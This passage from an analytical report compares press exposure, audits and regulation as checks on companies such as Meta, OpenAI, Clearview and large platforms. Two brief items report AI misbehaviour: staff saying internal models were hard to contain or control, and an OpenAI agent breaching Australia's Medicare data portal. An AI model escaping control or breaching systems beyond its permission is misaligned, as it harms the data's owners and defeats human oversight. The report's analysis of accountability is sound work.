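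Meta may still be taken to court over its chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from certain state investigations, which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, identified in a letter. The letter is not attached to the agreement, so the court papers don't show whether any of those investigations concern chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

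The attorneys general turned to OpenAI next, and eight of them sued it on 14 October 2026. They filed separate cases but used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints shared long identical passages. Many of the accusations echoed those against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that Texas sued nine days later and that New York and California passed further child-safety laws on AI that month. Nearly every state attorney general also urged Congress to legislate two months after the Meta settlement, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

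The federal government moved more slowly. The FTC does not seem to have published anything from its chatbot study, although CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a separate investigation in September 2026.

More than a year after the story, the case had reached agencies with the power to act, but no court or regulator appears to have penalised Meta for the chatbot rules themselves. Meta had added some safeguards, including alerts to parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October 2026 it also brought parental supervision to its Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see the topics their children raise there but not the conversations. This protects teenagers'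 privacy, but parents can't tell from a list of topics whether the chatbot flirted, which was the fault Reuters exposed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands an exposé led to binding remedies, though its target was the government. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and told them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. It used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began to expose the affair in 2018.

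Before the reporters took up the story, the National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. This had little effect. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court also upheld the rule that a parent who made a small error must repay the whole sum. The reporters brought out new documents and kept publishing stories while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. The reporters and the MPs gave each other material.

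The junior finance minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the entire cabinet resigned. The government promised victims at least 30,000 euros each. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

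Much of this depended on the target being a public body. Dutch ministers have to answer parliament's questions, and parliament can hold a formal inquiry and bring down the cabinet. Nobody has comparable power over OpenAI or Meta. Some penalties that would hurt a company also do less harm to a government, because when one public body pays a fine to the state, no shareholder loses money. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months after resigning and stayed in office.

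The case also shows why software shouldn't get all the blame. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but the ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law and from officials who treated minor mistakes as fraud, and both would have remained if the model had been switched off.

### Clearview AI after the fines

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. In January 2020, Kashmir Hill revealed in The New York Times that the then little-known company had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. A police officer could upload a stranger's picture and get back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it over the previous year.

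The exposé gave regulators new evidence, since most had never heard of Clearview, and they acted on it, though slowly. Canada's privacy commissioners concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the law, after it had already left the Canadian market. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. Several of the regulators also ordered it to delete their residents' data.

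These remedies are binding on paper, but European regulators have struggled to collect the fines or enforce the deletion orders. Clearview is an American company with no office in the European Union, and it maintained that European law did not apply to it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it put the database at more than 30 billion photographs, ten times the number in Hill's story, and said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In the deterrence formula, a fine counts only if someone can make the company pay it, so the 90.5 million euros in European fines may have done almost nothing to deter Clearview.

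The binding remedy came from a 2008 Illinois law that bars companies from collecting people's faceprints without consent and lets individuals sue. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the law four months after the Times story, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. The court could enforce this because Clearview and its customers were within reach.

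Police forces could still buy the service, and Clearview is still in business. Like the robocall companies, it has little to fear from bad publicity, because its customers want exactly what the Times described. Some police departments probably first heard of the product from the coverage.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Reporters can test a face search engine or a chatbot themselves, but they rely almost entirely on insiders to learn how a laboratory treats its staff or what an unreleased model does. A contract that keeps insiders quiet therefore also prevents other stories on these subjects.

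On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a contract that barred them from ever criticising the company and from saying that the contract existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that for many was most of their wealth.

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that they would keep their equity and that it released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless that promise was mutual.

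The evidence that Piper's report caused OpenAI to change its policy is strong. OpenAI withdrew the specific terms the report had described, its chief executive responded to it publicly, and no regulator had yet intervened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had already risked his equity by refusing to sign, but that alone had not changed the policy.

OpenAI also needed the goodwill of the people affected. It competes for a small number of researchers, and its current employees could see that they would face the same contract when they left. Similarly, American workplaces became safer after a press release about a neighbouring workplace, but only where workers had some bargaining power.

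The reversal should also last, at least for those who received a written release, because they can show it in court if OpenAI changes its mind. The argument over secrecy continued in July 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting problems to the authorities.

### Six days in November 2026

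On 24 November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

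The story may have caused the delay that followed it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but this doesn't rule the story out, since people don't usually call a news report an incident, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to present a decision as the company's own. At least three other explanations also fit the order of events.

Worried employees may have caused both the Axios story and Anthropic's decision to delay. People who fear a model tell their managers as well as reporters, and managers can act without waiting for a story. Or the decision may have come first, and the internal debate over it may have led staff to talk to Axios. Anthropic's reply in the story supports one of these two explanations. The company said it might slow down or hold back, so some discussion of a delay had probably begun before publication, though perhaps not before Axios called for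 comment. Meta's deletion of its rules shows that a reporter's questions can have an effect before the story is published.

The third possibility is coincidence, which is likelier than it sounds. Suppose a leading AI company announces a notable safety measure twice a month on average, at random times. The expected number in any six days is 0.4, so the chance that at least one follows a given story within six days is

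$$1 - e^{-0.4} \approx 33\%.$$

A reader who counts announcements by either of two such companies would find a match 55% of the time ($1 - e^{-0.8}$), even if neither company paid attention to the press.

A six-week training delay is rarer than an ordinary safety announcement, so coincidence is less plausible here than those figures suggest. But the short gap between the story and the delay does little to distinguish between the remaining explanations. OpenAI's reversal in 2024 was about as quick, and the evidence linking it to Vox is that the company gave up the same clause the story described. In Anthropic's case, Axios described models that staff considered unsafe to release, but the company postponed training a different model that did not exist yet.

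Dated records, which only insiders can supply, would largely settle whether the Axios story caused Anthropic's delay. If managers had approved the delay before Axios first contacted the company, the story cannot have caused it. If they approved it on 27 November after a meeting about the coverage, the story probably did.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if Axios was entirely responsible for the delay, that is a small effect unless Anthropic uses the time to make the next model safer, and nobody outside the company can yet check whether it does.

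## How formal audits and regulation compare

The main advantage of a formal audit is access to a company's models and records. With that access, an auditor could check how Anthropic uses its six-week delay, which reporters cannot do from outside. But in two early schemes for auditing algorithms, in New York City and the European Union, the audited companies control so much of the process that the results reveal little about how their software behaves.

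### The steps of an audit

An auditor first decides what to examine, then needs criteria for judging the system, access to it, and tests that produce evidence. The audit ends with a report and, ideally, a remedy for any problems the auditor found. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants and candidates for promotion, has a weakness at each of these steps.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law on hiring software, describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on their websites and notify applicants.

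Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. It applies if they rely on the software's score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 45% can conclude that the law does not apply, but it would need an audit for the same software if it reversed those weights.

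The main criterion is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

If the software advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied.

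Most employers lease the software from a vendor, and the law puts no duties on vendors, so usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit could fail to flag a tool that rejects everyone over 50.

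The city keeps no central collection of reports, and the law does not require employers to fix anything. An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because a discrimination suit based on the published figures could cost far more than the fine. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year.

### 18 audits among 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse figures may have kept them private, so the published audits do not show that hiring software in New York is fair.

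An outsider cannot tell from the missing audits how many of the 373 employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have finished an audit and withheld it on legal advice, or posted it where the students did not look. It could also have notified applicants by email or post. Only some of these explanations describe violations. On the students' evidence alone, the share of employers without a required audit could be anything from zero to 95%.

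Some employers also stopped using the software, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may be the law's largest effect on conduct, but a count of published audits can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law. A later search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, described in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found few more reports. By November 2024, they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

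### The state checks the city

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. Auditors had called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

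The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods they used, and how the companies posted the results. The department took its list of companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outsiders had in effect chosen whom it examined, and the list left out employers that had published nothing.

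*Null Compliance* says the law doesn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that it does. The department itself blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives, to study why it receives so few, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Enforcement still depends on complaints from applicants, who rarely know whether software has scored them.

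### Yearly audits of Europe's platforms

Auditors get much better access under the Digital Services Act, but there too the companies choose and pay them. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Auditors must recommend changes if their opinion is not positive, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

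In the first round of audits, every platform except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion. In the second, 19 of the 21 platforms that published reports did, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The share of negative opinions across all obligations fell from 11% to 6%. Some of the fall may be because platforms fixed problems, but the second round also included four new platforms, and two of the others had changed auditors. The figures come from KPMG, which audits platforms itself and has an interest in the scheme's reputation.

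KPMG found that the most common failure in the second round of audits was in the notices platforms send to people who report illegal content. In 43% of the reports, the auditor gave a negative opinion on whether these notices arrived promptly and explained how to appeal. Auditors can check a duty like this against records, but they have more trouble checking the accuracy of what platforms publish about themselves. Zornetta (2026) found this problem across the 19 first-round reports.

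The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or elections, is the hardest to audit. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had the right procedures and paperwork. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to do this but did not say whether any feature had needed an assessment.

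Auditors also avoided the most disputed questions. An industry group advised them that they should often withhold an opinion when the European Commission was already investigating a platform, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

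FTI Consulting, the auditor of the social network X, did not follow this advice. It gave X negative opinions on its risk duties and noted that X claimed to have assessed data-related risks but did not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it to protect independence. But BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation, where FTI had been critical.

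### What the Commission did

The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for poor advertising transparency and misleading verification badges. Its investigation of X's risk duties, the subject of FTI's criticism, was still open. In July 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site AliExpress 550 million euros for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Stan (2026) called this the largest penalty under the Act so far in *AliExpress fine*.

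The European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November. On 3 December it issued another against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures to promote false investments. With these findings, the Commission has fined or formally accused all four platforms for which the first auditors withheld an opinion on risk duties.

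Meta had identified the scam risk in its own reports, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the first four yearly assessments, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. Meta can still examine the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

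A case can also end with binding commitments. TikTok agreed to build a public archive of its advertisements, and in November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and complain about decisions, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Such commitments do more for users than a fine if the company keeps them. When KPMG counted cases for its report on the second round, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but only three investigations had ended, two with commitments and one with a fine.

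### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution, but a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

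In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest kept the old one. Plants in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' also earned more.

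Toward the end, the researchers ran back-checks at plants in both groups. The table shows the results for airborne particles. A reading counts as "just below the limit" if it was between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
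| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut that share to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

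Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to have consequences. In New York, Local Law 144 itself sets no consequences for a terrible impact ratio in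 an honest audit.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The results also cover only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### What AI audits have adopted

Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks for its own audits in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a group that funds evaluations of development programmes. New York's law and the Digital Services Act include none of these measures. Companies under both laws choose and pay their auditors, and neither law links an auditor's pay to accuracy. The comptroller's second look at 32 New York audits resembled a back-check, but it happened once and relied on published documents rather than new measurements of the software.

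Random assignment of auditors would have stopped X from replacing a critical auditor with one likely to withhold its opinion. It would have done less to reduce the number of withheld opinions, since most of the available auditors followed the same industry advice. Auditors would also still lack criteria. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against numerical limits, but no comparable limit exists for how much a platform may endanger an election.

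Back-checks should transfer to AI more easily. A second auditor could rerun a random sample of the first auditor's chatbot tests and compare failure rates, much as the Gujarat bonus used an average across several pollutants.

### Labels and penalty records in China

Chinese regulators often combine enforcement with publicity. On 12 February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published a batch of "typical cases" against platforms that had carried AI-generated content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. The regulator chooses these cases to warn other companies, much as a broadcaster chooses targets. They therefore show what it will punish but not how many platforms comply.

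A label also addresses a narrower problem than the one CCTV exposed a month later. Readers could have learned from a label that software wrote the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband, but not that the wristband didn't exist. False reviews that people write by hand don't need a label.

Chinese penalties can be large. In April 2026 the market regulator fined seven shopping platforms 3.6 billion yuan for failing to check food sellers' licences, and fined the companies' legal representatives another 19.7 million yuan, according to CMS's *China regulatory update*. Two months earlier, the regulator had summoned seven platform operators, apparently over New Year cash giveaways that promoted AI, and told them to obey the law.

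China also publishes ordinary penalties in a national online register that opened in October 2014. Yu, Xia and Duan (2023), in *市场监管与企业成长*, studied its effects using about 2.9 million yearly company records from 2000 to 2018. They compared unlisted companies with listed ones, which already had to disclose such information. After the register opened, the yearly chance of a penalty fell by about 2.1 percentage points at unlisted companies relative to listed ones.

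The 2.1-point relative drop probably overstates deterrence. Only 1.5% of all the yearly records included a penalty, and nearly 99% of the records belonged to unlisted companies, so those companies' penalty rate could barely have fallen that far. Part of the relative change probably came from more penalties for listed companies. Penalties are also an imperfect measure of conduct because they depend on how hard officials look for violations.

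More surprisingly, the study also found that after a company's first penalty, its profits were about 12% higher and its assets 7% higher than those of similar companies without one. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is no longer clear by the fifth year, although their estimates for that year are still positive and statistically significant. They think penalties spur companies to improve, and found that penalised companies spent more on selling and applied for more patents. But growing companies may also attract more inspectors, and matching penalised companies with others of similar size and profit cannot fully rule out that explanation.

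However, profits were about 11% lower after penalties for advertising and trademark offences, and about 7% lower after tax penalties. Most of the companies in the study made goods for other businesses, and those customers may never look at the register, whereas misleading advertising concerns the public directly. A public record is therefore a much weaker form of exposure than a television programme. The study measures growth, so it cannot show whether the penalised companies behaved better, but a penalty is a poor deterrent if companies expect their growth to make up for it.

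### Duties to report incidents

Some AI failures happen where neither a reporter nor a yearly auditor is likely to see them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

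A legal duty to report incidents is meant to close this gap. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". How well such a duty works depends on how the law defines "serious". If the definition depends on the harm done, a company could leave out a case like the Medicare breach, where the effects were small but the agent's conduct was alarming. The company also has to notice the incident, so the law needs to penalise poor monitoring as well as failure to report.

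Even a company that knows about a serious incident may prefer to hide it. Suppose that publicity about the incident costs the company $C$, that the incident comes out anyway with probability $q$, and that the fine for concealment is $F$. Reporting is cheaper than hiding if $C < q(C + F)$, which means that

$$F > C\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Suppose publicity about an incident costs a company 20 million, and a hidden incident has a 25% chance of coming out. The fine for hiding it must then exceed 60 million to make reporting cheaper on average. If reporters and whistleblowers raise that chance to 50%, a fine above 20 million is enough. A country with few technology reporters therefore needs a larger fine to make a reporting duty work as well as it does where the press is active.

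The calculation assumes that publicity harms the company equally whether it confesses or gets caught. If the public forgives a confession more easily, a smaller fine is enough. A regulator could also keep minor reports confidential, which makes reporting less damaging to the company, but the public then learns less.

### Exposure, audit and regulation side by side

Acting quickly against a company makes it harder to treat the company fairly. CCTV can damage a company in one evening partly because it keeps its evidence secret until the broadcast, at some risk to accuracy. The Commission lets Meta read the file and respond, which is one reason the Commission's cases take years. Auditors also give companies plenty of time to respond, but cannot force them to act.

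| | Exposure | Audit | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Google removed two health summaries within days of the Guardian's story, but ProPublica needed two years to investigate COMPAS | Once a year under both the New York and EU laws | More than two and a half years from opening proceedings to a preliminary finding against Meta (Xinhua) |
| Coverage | About nine cases a year on the 315 gala | 21 large platforms published EU audits in 2025 (Compact); 18 of 391 New York employers had posted one (*Null Compliance*) | 15 EU investigations from 58 requests for information (KPMG) |
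| Access | Whatever customers, insiders and public records provide; Broward County gave ProPublica 18,610 people's scores | Full access by law in the EU, though X failed to produce one assessment (Albert); New York auditors usually cannot see inside the vendor's software | The AI Act allows inspection of source code, but the evaluation unit began with 36 staff |
| Independence | Reporters have no contract with the target, but the head of CCTV's finance channel also ran the network's advertising | The company chooses and pays; X replaced a critical auditor (Albert) | Companies do not choose the regulator, but the EU expects political retaliation from Washington (Albert) |
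| Right of reply | Varies; Reuters questioned Meta before publishing, while the gala keeps its targets secret | Companies publish a response to the recommendations; X used its response to reject them (Albert) | Meta can examine the file and reply in writing (Xinhua) |
| Penalty | British financial firms that wronged customers lost 2.31% of their value beyond fines and compensation; those that harmed outsiders lost nothing measurable | None from the auditor | 550 million euros for AliExpress (Stan), but European regulators have struggled to collect from Clearview |
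| Follow-up | Optional; ProPublica retested Facebook's advertising after 13 months | Yearly, but X's second auditor withheld its opinion on the disputed duties (Albert) | A court supervised Meta's housing advertisements for years; New York's department declined to investigate all 17 potential violations (Timko and Schmidt) |
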